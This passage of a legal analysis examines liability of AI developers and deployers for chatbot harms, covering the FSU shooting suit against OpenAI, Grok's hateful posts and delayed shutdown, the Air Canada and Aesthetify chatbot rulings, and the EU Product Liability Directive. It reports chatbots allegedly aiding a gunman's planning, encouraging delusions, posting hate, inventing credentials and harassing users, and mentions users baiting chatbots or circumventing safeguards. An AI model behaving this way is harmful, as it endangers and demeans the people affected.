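The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is an important test of that defence. The gunman shot seven people, two of whom died. Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, is suing OpenAI for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death (Reason, *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, 2026). State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims on campus (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026). Chat records obtained by police indicate that he also used it to justify his violent thoughts (CyberScoop, *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence*).

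Joshi's complaint alleges that the conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that Phoenix Ikner, the accused, was planning imminent harm. It alleges that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was not properly designed to recognise the threat, and that it "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions. Records show that he was still consulting ChatGPT in his car in a university parking garage just before the attack, according to Central Florida Public Media (2026).

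OpenAI defends the individual answers. Its spokesman told De Vynck that ChatGPT's responses were factual, could be found in public sources, and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. Reason similarly argues that the chatbot gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a series of questions can be alarming even if each one is ordinary. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable developer should have built its chatbot to notice the pattern.

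In a motion to dismiss that Law360 reported in September 2026, OpenAI argued in part that it didn't know about the gunman's plans. By October it was asking the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argued that it wasn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

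OpenAI has also filed dozens of motions to dismiss American lawsuits by victims and families of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Neither court appears to have ruled on these motions by early December 2026.

If the Florida case continues, causation will still be difficult to prove. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects causation to decide negligence and wrongful death claims against chatbot developers, with the outcome depending heavily on the facts. In California, where families have brought several such suits, courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Months of encouragement from a chatbot are more likely to meet that test than information the gunman could have found elsewhere in a minute.

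OpenAI's argument about public facts would do little to help the developer in the shop example, because the model composed the abuse and a user could not have looked it up. The argument would also be weaker if a chatbot had praised an attacker's racism or urged him on.

### When the person suing is the user

A user who asks a chatbot to insult him for his religion weakens any lawsuit he later brings over the insult. In most states, a claimant's own fault reduces his damages, and in some it can bar the claim. He may also have consented to the insult. A defamation claim would fail if nobody else saw the reply.

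A user who asks a chatbot a question does not always consent to what it says. The Restatement (Second) of Torts protects someone who makes an honest inquiry to find out what a defamer has been saying. A man who hears that a chatbot calls him a criminal should be able to check without losing his claim over what it has told others. His claim would be weaker if he had coaxed the chatbot into making the accusation.

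Google made that kind of accusation against Robert Starbuck. In November 2025 it told the Delaware court that he had deliberately misused its AI tools to make them "hallucinate" the statements, and that he had not named anyone who was misled. His lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

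In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had asked the court to assume that manipulative inputs produced the AI's supposed admission of bias against Starbuck. Adams would not assume this before seeing any evidence, but did not decide whether Google was right.

Starbuck also alleges that other people saw false statements. He says one woman asked him about assault allegations that a Google tool had reported, and that a Google tool led another person to believe he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Adams accepted these allegations for now without requiring names. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that both people would eventually have to be identified and questioned. Google's logs could be even more useful, since they might show who typed the prompts and whether anyone else got similar answers to a neutral question.

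OpenAI has blamed the user in a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. It said he had circumvented the safeguards, and the chatbot encouraged him 74 times in five months to call a crisis hotline, according to De Vynck. OpenAI can cite those referrals as proof that the safeguards worked. The parents can reply that the software detected danger 74 times and still let the conversations continue. The case shows why a record of repeated refusals or warnings may not settle who was at fault, though it isn't about hateful output. Courts generally count a dead person's own fault against the family in a wrongful death claim, although a jury may expect less care from a distressed teenager than from an adult.

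None of this applies to the woman whom the shop's chatbot abused. She never opened the chat or agreed to anything, and the users who baited the chatbot were not acting for her. Their fault might affect how much each defendant pays, but she does not share it. Even if she had argued with the chatbot after its first insult, she would not have been inviting more abuse.

### Whom people blame

Foreseeability and fault are often questions for a jury, so ordinary intuitions about blame can affect the result. Scherer noticed that headlines about Tay overwhelmingly focused on the people who had talked to it rather than on its designers, although most of the articles stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the problem.

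*Talking to Bots* (2016), by Gina Neff and Peter Nagy, examined what people wrote online about Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Some described Tay as a victim of abusive users, while others treated it as a threat and an example of how AI goes wrong. This was a qualitative study of online comments, so it can't show what proportion of the public, or of a jury, would blame Microsoft.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less.

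The researchers therefore worried that juries would be too lenient about faulty automated cars. Jurors might be even more inclined to blame a troll, who is trying to cause harm, than a driver, who is supposed to prevent a crash. A developer whose badly designed filter failed could then fare better with a jury if users had baited the chatbot than if they had asked it an innocent question.

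## Judging the warnings, the release and the response

Jurors who mostly blame the trolls may still wonder why nobody warned the shop what an instruction to be edgy could do, tested how the chatbot handled hostile users before launch, or switched it off sooner. The woman could sue the developer over the missing warning, which is a product defect, and the shop for negligence over the lack of such testing and the slow shutdown.

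### Warning someone who can act

An adequate warning is prominent enough for people to notice and explains what the danger is, how serious and likely it is, and how to avoid it. A line under a chat window stating that AI can make mistakes meets few of these requirements. It doesn't mention abuse, and the only precaution it suggests, checking the facts, doesn't protect people from insults.

A better-worded disclaimer in the chat window still wouldn't help the woman, because she never opened the chat. Disclaimers helped OpenAI in Mark Walters's defamation suit because they affected how one reader understood a false statement. The shop's disclaimer would not have stopped its chatbot from posting about her.

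Warnings can protect strangers, though. A label telling people to keep children away from a lawnmower protects children who can't read, because the person mowing can act on it. In the shop example, the shop can act on a warning by changing the prompt or turning on the filter, so the warning that matters most to the woman is the one the developer gives the shop.

That warning should be specific. Using the invented results of the replay test, the developer could write that an edgy instruction raised the rate of hateful replies under hostile questioning from 0.6% to 8.0%, and that the optional filter cut it to 0.4%. The developer could also explain where to find the setting. A general notice that "outputs may be offensive" gives the shop none of the information it needs.

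The woman must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference. Some states presume that the shop would have followed it, while others require evidence. The filter would have stopped about 95% of the hateful replies, so a warning to turn it on would probably have spared her only if the chance of the shop obeying was at least 53% (0.53 × 0.95 is just over half). Emails in which the shop's staff joked about Grok's hateful output and asked for something similar would weaken this claim, though they would help her prove that the shop was careless.

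Under the 1998 Restatement, a good warning doesn't excuse a bad design, so a developer that could reasonably have made the filter compulsory for edgy prompts can't avoid liability just by recommending it.

Leading developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its test results, limitations and dangers. According to Fortune (2025), xAI released Grok 4 without one, and said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details. The missing card doesn't prove a warning defect, since xAI may have briefed its business customers privately. xAI could also argue that news coverage of "MechaHitler" had made the danger obvious, and the law seldom requires a warning about an obvious danger. But a shop can't learn from news reports about Nazi posts which settings prevent them.

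The duty to warn can continue after a sale. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company had learned that the brakes on some new Buicks could fail, and told its dealers but not the owners. A mechanic who forgot that one car's brakes were out drove it into a colleague, who lost a leg. The Supreme Court of Michigan held that the company should have warned the owners promptly, although the injured man was not one of them. Under the Restatement's version of the rule, which not every state accepts, the duty depends on whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, whether they can act on it, and whether the risk justifies the effort. A developer that hosts its model can easily meet the practical conditions, because it has a list of customers and can message them all in minutes. The woman would have difficulty relying on the rule because it concerns harm to people or property,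 and courts may not count an insult as such harm.

### What a careful deployer does

Negligence in running a chatbot can occur at any point from choosing the model to dealing with the people it has hurt.

| Duty | Useful evidence | What a breach looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a suitable model | Comparisons of models, and the developer's test results | Picking a model for public replies without asking how it fails |
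| Write the system prompt | Drafts, approvals and messages about tone | Asking for edginess with no limit on whom the chatbot may attack |
| Test before release | The test conversations and their results | Trying only polite questions, or retesting a new model but not a new prompt |
| Limit public posting | Rules on who can trigger a post and who approves it | Letting any stranger make the chatbot post about a named person |
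| Monitor | Alerts, complaints, checked samples and staff rotas | Learning about the abuse from the news |
| Stop the system | The times of the first alert and the shutdown | Leaving the chatbot on while staff look for the cause |
| Correct and notify | Deleted posts, tests of the fix, messages to people named | Deleting the post but leaving the cause in place |

The woman doesn't need to prove every kind of breach, but any breach she relies on must have contributed to her injury. What counts as reasonable also depends on the deployer. A small shop can't retrain a model or employ a night shift, but it can keep its chatbot's replies private or approve each one before publishing it.

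Internal messages are often the best evidence about a prompt. Ashley St. Clair said Musk would show her messages in which he told xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'" (roughly, more unapologetic), as Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. She is suing xAI and is in a custody dispute with Musk, so a court would want to see the messages themselves.

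xAI said in July 2025 that it follows standard procedures before releasing changes to Grok on X, including hostile testing of new models with simulated users. Yet an update that revived old instructions went live. Either nobody ran those tests on the update, or the tests missed the problem. xAI later replayed the threads that had triggered Grok's hateful posts to check that its repair worked. After Tay, a thread full of bigoted users was also an obvious case to test before release.

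### The 16 hours

The July update was live for 16 hours, from about 11 p.m. on 7 July until xAI disabled the chatbot at about 3 p.m. the next day. In the statement that Engadget quotes, xAI said it noticed "undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. So xAI took between about one and 13 hours to notice the problem, and at least three more to stop the posts.

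The delay in noticing is a monitoring issue. Most of the delay was overnight in California, which is a poor excuse for a service that people use all over the world. Checking even a small sample of posts can catch a sudden change quickly. Suppose a fault raises a chatbot's rate of hateful replies from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A person or second model checking 100 random replies an hour would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one hateful reply within three hours. Without the fault, the chance over the same three hours would be only about 3%.

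xAI's delay after noticing the posts is harder to defend. Staff can stop a chatbot from posting in public while they look for the cause, and restoring the previous version is often quicker than understanding what went wrong. xAI could answer that the first few bad posts looked isolated, and that shutting down a popular service over them would have been excessive. That defense might be right at eight in the morning, but it is much less convincing by noon. Its strength depends on how many posts staff had seen by then, which only xAI's logs would record.

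The timing also affects who can sue over each failure. Someone whom Grok abused at midnight could complain about the testing but not about the slow shutdown, because even a reasonable company would not have reacted that fast. Someone it abused at 2 p.m. could complain about both.

On 9 July xAI said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to CBS News. If xAI could do this in a day, it could presumably have done it earlier, although the limits on using later repairs as evidence would apply here too.

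A correction can also be too narrow. When Grok 4 picked up the "MechaHitler" surname from the web, xAI added an instruction, which Willison reproduces, that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's own identity. That addresses the surname but would not stop Grok from relying on a false web page about someone else. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that the published prompt still included an instruction not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. Keeping that instruction was not necessarily careless, since xAI blamed others for the hateful posts. But once xAI knew that people connected it with Nazi posts, the company had good reason to test it, and a claimant would ask for the results.

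xAI's detailed apology came three days after the posts and addressed the public in general. American law imposes no general duty to tell a person that a chatbot has insulted her, so failing to notify the woman would matter mainly if it made her injury worse. It could easily do so if the post included her address or encouraged people to visit, because she would have lost the chance to take precautions.

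### How many people were watching Grok

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, contrasts xAI's team size with its estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. That is roughly 28 million or more users per team member.

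The ratio is weak evidence about hateful output, because the team worked to prevent major harms, such as people building cyberweapons, while other staff were responsible for Grok's behaviour. A company with three safety staff and an automatic cut-off might also do better than one with dozens of safety staff but nobody allowed to switch the chatbot off.

Some other reporting is more useful to a claimant. X's safety teams found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact with concerns, which could delay a shutdown however many people worked there. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had assessed Grok. A company with no written assessment of a product's risks will struggle to show that it took reasonable care to prevent them.

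Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a suit he filed in California in June 2026 that he repeatedly complained to the company that its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, including "fomenting discrimination". He also alleges that his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give a presentation on safety. xAI did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim's claims are only allegations. An email from him about hateful output, dated before July 2025, would be far better evidence than a headcount because it would show that xAI knew of the risk. The Decoder repeats an anonymous former employee's remark that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", but the remark would count for little unless that person testified about particular decisions.

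### Official guidance as evidence of reasonable care

A jury deciding what a careful company would have done can look at published guidance. In 2024, NIST, the US government's standards institute, issued a voluntary profile for generative AI, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. The public working group behind it focused on governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. The profile lists hateful content as a risk of generative AI, and one of its roughly 200 suggestions is to plan how to halt a system that becomes too dangerous.

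Breaking a voluntary guideline doesn't make a company liable. But the woman's expert could use the profile to show that testing and shutdown plans were familiar precautions when the shop launched its chatbot, and the shop would then have to explain why it had neither. A deployer that followed the profile could cite it in its defence. KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, says NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity may similarly serve as a benchmark of diligence, although it is voluntary. Texas has gone further by statute. A company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review can cite substantial compliance with the generative AI profile as a defence, though only against the state's attorney general.

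Following common practice is not a complete defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because their crews had no working radios and missed the forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same reasoning, xAI could not excuse a slow shutdown by showing that its rivals were just as slow.

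The profile's breadth is also a weakness, because a shop could claim to have tested its chatbot after asking it ten polite questions. *Operational Agency* proposes that courts examine a system's actual safeguards as a stand-in for the standard of care. That would make it harder for a shop to win with paperwork, but a court would still need a benchmark for how good the safeguards should have been.

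### Deployers in court

The best-known ruling against a deployer is about an air fare. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. The chatbot had also linked to a page with the correct rule, as Business Law Today points out, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

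Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". Sookman (2024) explains that this is an old principle. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court remarked, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed.

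*Moffatt* gives much less guidance on how careful a deployer has to be. Sookman notes that Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, apparently didn't rely on a disclaimer, and reportedly wasn't using AI. With evidence of careful training and testing, the airline might have won. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

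The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, gave fuller reasons on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, had put an AI chatbot on its website. When someone asked whether its managing directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. In further answers it gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training. A consumer association sued, and the published judgment, available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the association that brought the case, deals with most of the excuses a deployer might try:

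| Aesthetify's argument | The court's answer |
| --- | --- |
| The chatbot works autonomously, and no human decided on the replies | It is a technical tool that Aesthetify chose to use and could control |
| Nobody can tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard caused the error | The answers are still the company's own conduct |
| A contractor built it, using only accurate text from the website | Aesthetify answers for its contractor |
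| The company couldn't have foreseen the false answers | Patients were bound to ask about qualifications, and language models are known to invent things |
| People know that AI makes mistakes | Many people trust a machine more than a person, and Aesthetify wouldn't have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted |

The court held Aesthetify's quick repair against it. After the association complained, the company had the chatbot switched off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when anyone used the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that blocked the word in replies. The court reasoned that if these changes were so easy to make afterwards, Aesthetify could reasonably have made them before launch. The company now risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition, but owed the association only €260 for its warning letter. The ruling was not yet final in June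 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two cases as a possible trend towards holding companies "effectively" strictly liable for what their chatbots say on their own websites. The cases give limited support for that reading, since the Canadian tribunal did require carelessness, even though it had little evidence of it, and the German association mainly wanted an order to stop. DLA Piper had found no similar American ruling. However, a 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants there can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

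### From wrong answers to abuse

The woman could use this reasoning to argue that if a false answer on a company's website is the company's own conduct, abuse on the shop's page should be too, and that hiring a contractor doesn't excuse the shop. The Hamm court's argument about easy repairs also supports her case, since the shop could have deleted one sentence from its prompt.

Other parts of Moffatt's case don't apply to the woman's. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because he was its customer, and he lost money by relying on what the chatbot told him. The woman is a stranger to the shop and didn't rely on anything, so she would need another basis for the shop's duty. An American court might refuse to find one if distress was her only injury. The First Amendment may also protect an insult, but it gives businesses very little protection when they mislead customers about their prices or qualifications.

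Preventing abuse is also harder. Aesthetify could fix its problem by listing its doctors' qualifications and blocking one word, but no single word covers every way of demeaning someone for her religion. A court would be asking too much if it expected an equally simple and complete fix from the shop.

The Hamm court also left open whether a deployer is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question, because the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral. The shop would rely heavily on that point being undecided, since users had baited its chatbot.

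### When a deployer becomes a maker

A deployer that rewrites the system prompt has changed how the product behaves, so the woman might argue that the shop is now one of its makers. No American court appears to have decided this for a chatbot. Existing rules about other products suggest rough answers:

| What the shop does | Whether a court would treat it as a maker |
| --- | --- |
| Picks a tone from the developer's menu | Very unlikely, because this is ordinary use |
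| Writes its own system prompt | Unlikely if it only uses the chatbot itself |
| Fine-tunes the model | More arguable, because it has altered the product |
| Supplies its adapted chatbot to other shops under its own name | Likely, if a chatbot is a product at all |

Supplying the chatbot to others matters most because the shop would then be distributing a product, not just using one. A company that sells another firm's product as its own, or assembles a product from other firms' parts, generally has the same liability as the manufacturer. If the shop packaged the model, its edgy prompt and a search tool as "SassyBot" and licensed it to florists, it could be liable as a manufacturer even though it had never trained a model.

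The woman's best argument for going further is how much the prompt increased the rate of hateful replies. But a driver who doubles a car's speed also makes it far more dangerous without becoming its manufacturer. The developer sold the shop a model that takes instructions, and the shop used it that way. The AI LEAD Act, the Senate's product liability bill, would make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, so the dispute would be over whether a prompt is a substantial modification.

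The label would often make little difference to the woman. If the shop's prompt was a foolish choice, she can sue for negligence, and a design claim would require much the same proof. The label would matter if the shop had approved a polite prompt and a careful employee had accidentally published an old edgy draft. She might then be unable to prove negligence, but if the shop counted as a maker, she could claim for a manufacturing defect because the live chatbot departed from its intended design.

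The developer has its own reason to call the shop a maker, because it could then rely on *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, the New York ruling on altered machines. That argument would be stronger if the developer had blocked edgy instructions and the shop had bypassed the block.

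## Applying the European Union's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually cited as Directive 2024/2853, treats a chatbot as a product and gives a test for whether a shop that rewrites the chatbot's prompt becomes one of its manufacturers. American courts are still arguing about the first question, and none appears to have decided the second. The directive makes manufacturers pay for certain injuries from defective products even if they were careful. The woman whom the shop's chatbot abused would find it much easier to prove a defect under this law, but she would get no compensation unless the abuse had made her ill.

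### When and where the directive applies

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 requires EU member states to pass their own laws by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved this cut-off by a day, and many summaries give it as 9 December. A 1985 law still governs older products, including the versions of Grok that posted about Hitler and Auschwitz in 2025. An older chatbot can come under the new rules later, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the update.

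Few countries were ready in good time. The law firm count in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) dates from about August:

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
| --- | --- |
| New law adopted | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Twelve, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along |
| First steps only | Seven, including France, Ireland and Austria |
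| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these countries may have finished since then, but Austria's draft was open for consultation until 12 November, and no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The delay matters because a person generally can't sue a private company on the directive alone. Claimants in countries that haven't adopted the new rules have to use existing national law. Judges must interpret that law to fit the directive as far as the national wording allows, but the wording may not cover software.

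### Software is a product but information is not

The directive defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. But part of the American dispute over the mushroom book still arises, because the directive does not count information as a product and excludes the content of files such as e-books.

The EU's highest court made a similar distinction under the 1985 law. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

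The developer would argue that abuse is content too. The woman could reply that the software composed the post while running, and that nobody had written it and stored it in a file. The directive's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that guide judges but don't create duties) refer to software causing damage "through its execution". Her argument seems stronger, because nearly everything a chatbot does consists of text, and excluding all of it would leave the rule about software with little effect on chatbots. But the developer could cite the *Krone* ruling, and the courts have yet to decide.

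### One test for every defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The woman would not have to choose between the American categories of manufacturing, design and warning defects. If the chatbot had no output filter, the court would apply the same test whether a faulty update had removed the filter or the developer had never planned one. Tolerating a high rate of hateful output in its own tests would not protect the developer either, because a court could find that rate unsafe in itself.

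Judges consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, which can differ from what people predict. People who remember Microsoft's chatbot Tay may predict that a chatbot will produce hateful output when provoked, but they can still be entitled to a safer one.

Foreseeable use counts, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The recitals give the examples of inattentive machine operators and children, neither of whom is much like someone deliberately baiting a chatbot. Another recital describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Baiting is certainly predictable, but in a country where incitement to hatred is a crime, the developer could argue that some of it isn't lawful.

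The court also considers a product's ability to keep learning after release. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, suggests that on one reading of the product liability rules, a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning would be beyond its manufacturer's control. But under the recitals to the adopted text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, as Tay was, "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

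A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, and a developer that hosts its own model can update it at any time. If the July 2025 update to Grok had happened under the new law and made someone ill, xAI could not have used the defence that the version it launched was not defective.

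Under the new law, a chatbot isn't defective just because a safer rival exists, so a poor score in the Anti-Defamation League's rankings would not be enough to prove a defect. A later update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective either. But a developer can't make an unsafe chatbot safe by listing everything that might go wrong with it.

The law also allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available. It would rarely help in cases of hateful output, which is one of the best-known chatbot faults. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence.

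### Getting the records, or doing without them

In much of Europe, claimants have fewer ways to make a company hand over its files than claimants in the United States do. Under the directive, once the woman presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. Her screenshots, and perhaps similar posts about other people, might be enough. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document.

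The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, and under the recitals, evidence includes documents that a company has to create by compiling what it already has. The developer might therefore have to produce a timeline of prompt changes instead of a million lines of logs. It is less clear that a court could make it run a replay test, because a new experiment goes further than compiling existing evidence. The woman can use the disclosure right only against a defendant. If she sues the developer alone, whether she can get the shop's emails depends on national law.

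She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Parliament and Council added several presumptions to help her:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | Defect |
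| The chatbot was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as the example of an obvious malfunction. Grok's sudden remarks about "white genocide" in answers on unrelated subjects come fairly close to that. One hateful reply after an hour of baiting does not, because the developer could make a serious argument that nothing had malfunctioned.

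The presumption for excessively difficult cases is the most useful one in claims involving AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why its workings make proof hard. She then has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make this presumption easier to obtain. That may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

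### The same post with and without an illness

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death and personal injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Personal injury includes psychological damage only if it is medically recognised. According to the recitals, a doctor must have certified the damage, and it must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment.

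The law's list of compensable harms does not include insult, humiliation or damage to reputation. Under the recitals, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss should not by themselves lead to liability under the law. Companies and other organisations can't claim at all, so Campact, which Grok had falsely described as state-funded, would have to rely on other laws.

Suppose the woman is a freelance translator in a member state that has adopted the directive. Suppose also that the shop's chatbot reached the market in 2027, the abuse stayed online for a weekend, and she lost clients worth €5,000 after they saw it. In one version, she develops panic attacks and a psychiatrist diagnoses an anxiety disorder. In the other, she is humiliated and sleeps badly for two weeks but has no illness.

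| Loss | Award with a diagnosed illness | Award without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | €2,000 | None needed |
| Income lost while too ill to work | €3,000 | None lost this way |
| Pain and suffering from the illness | €4,000, if national law allows it | €0 |
| Humiliation apart from the illness | €0 | €0 |
| Clients who left (€5,000) | €0 | €0 |
| **Total** | **€9,000** | **€0** |

She can recover the losses caused by her illness, but not the value of the clients who left, because they left over the post rather than her health. If she had not become ill, she could recover nothing from the developer for the post, even if she could prove the defect.

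Even with the diagnosis, she could lose. She must show that the post caused her illness, and the developer would look for other causes, such as a divorce or an earlier anxiety disorder. The court can also order her to disclose relevant evidence, which might include her medical records. She could ask the court to presume causation by arguing that such an illness is typical of the defect, but the recitals base that presumption mainly on similar cases, and there are hardly any.

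A study of the companion chatbot Replika gives some idea of how many users might suffer distress that falls short of the law's threshold for psychological damage. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched 35,105 negative app reviews and identified 800 that complained of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Many reviewers described disgust or disappointment. A few reported worse effects, including one who described "numerous panic attacks" and sleepless nights. Even that reviewer would need a diagnosis, not just an app review, to prove damage. The study covers unwanted sexual messages rather than hateful ones, but the same rule on psychological damage would apply to both.

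Unlike the law of insult or defamation, the directive doesn't require the words to be about the claimant. A Holocaust survivor who became clinically ill after reading a chatbot's denial of the gas chambers could bring a claim, though proving causation would be hard.

The directive leaves other national claims alone, so the woman who stayed well could still sue over a gross insult in Germany.

### Changes by the shop

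Under the directive, a company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its own name or trademark on it is liable as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand, and notes that they would be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. If the shop calls its chatbot "SassyBot by" followed by the shop's name, the woman could argue that it has presented itself as the manufacturer. The shop would reply that it sells flowers, not chatbots. But a product supplied free of charge can still be covered, as long as the supply is commercial.

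The shop could also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the model outside the developer's control and then offering it to the public. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

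The edgy instruction clearly increased the risk, as the replay test showed. But a developer that sells a model designed to take instructions about tone has presumably foreseen that some customers will write rude ones. If its licence allows them, it has also consented to the change, which keeps the modification within its control. The shop would then probably not be a manufacturer on this ground. It might be if the developer had blocked edgy instructions and the shop had got round the block. (One recital suggests that a change in risk alone is enough, but the article itself requires both conditions, and a recital can't override an article.)

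If the shop does count as the manufacturer, the developer may still be liable, because the maker of a defective component is liable as well. The developer would have a defence if it proved that the shop's design of the finished chatbot caused the defect. The edgy prompt gives the developer a good argument, but the woman could reply that it supplied a model that would run such a prompt without a filter.

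### Baiting by others and by the claimant

Blaming the trolls who provoked a chatbot helps its developer less in the European Union than in many American states. The new Product Liability Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person when a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. Its example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw. A chatbot that ordinary baiting can turn abusive is a similar case. The developer would therefore do better to argue that the chatbot was not defective, for instance because the users had worked for days to defeat a good filter and nobody is entitled to expect a perfect one.

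A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation because of the claimant's own fault. A man who spent an evening goading a chatbot into insulting his religion, and then became ill, could lose some or all of his claim. The woman did not goad the chatbot. Under the directive, a clause in the developer's terms that excluded this liability would have no effect against an injured person, even one who had accepted the terms.

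### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

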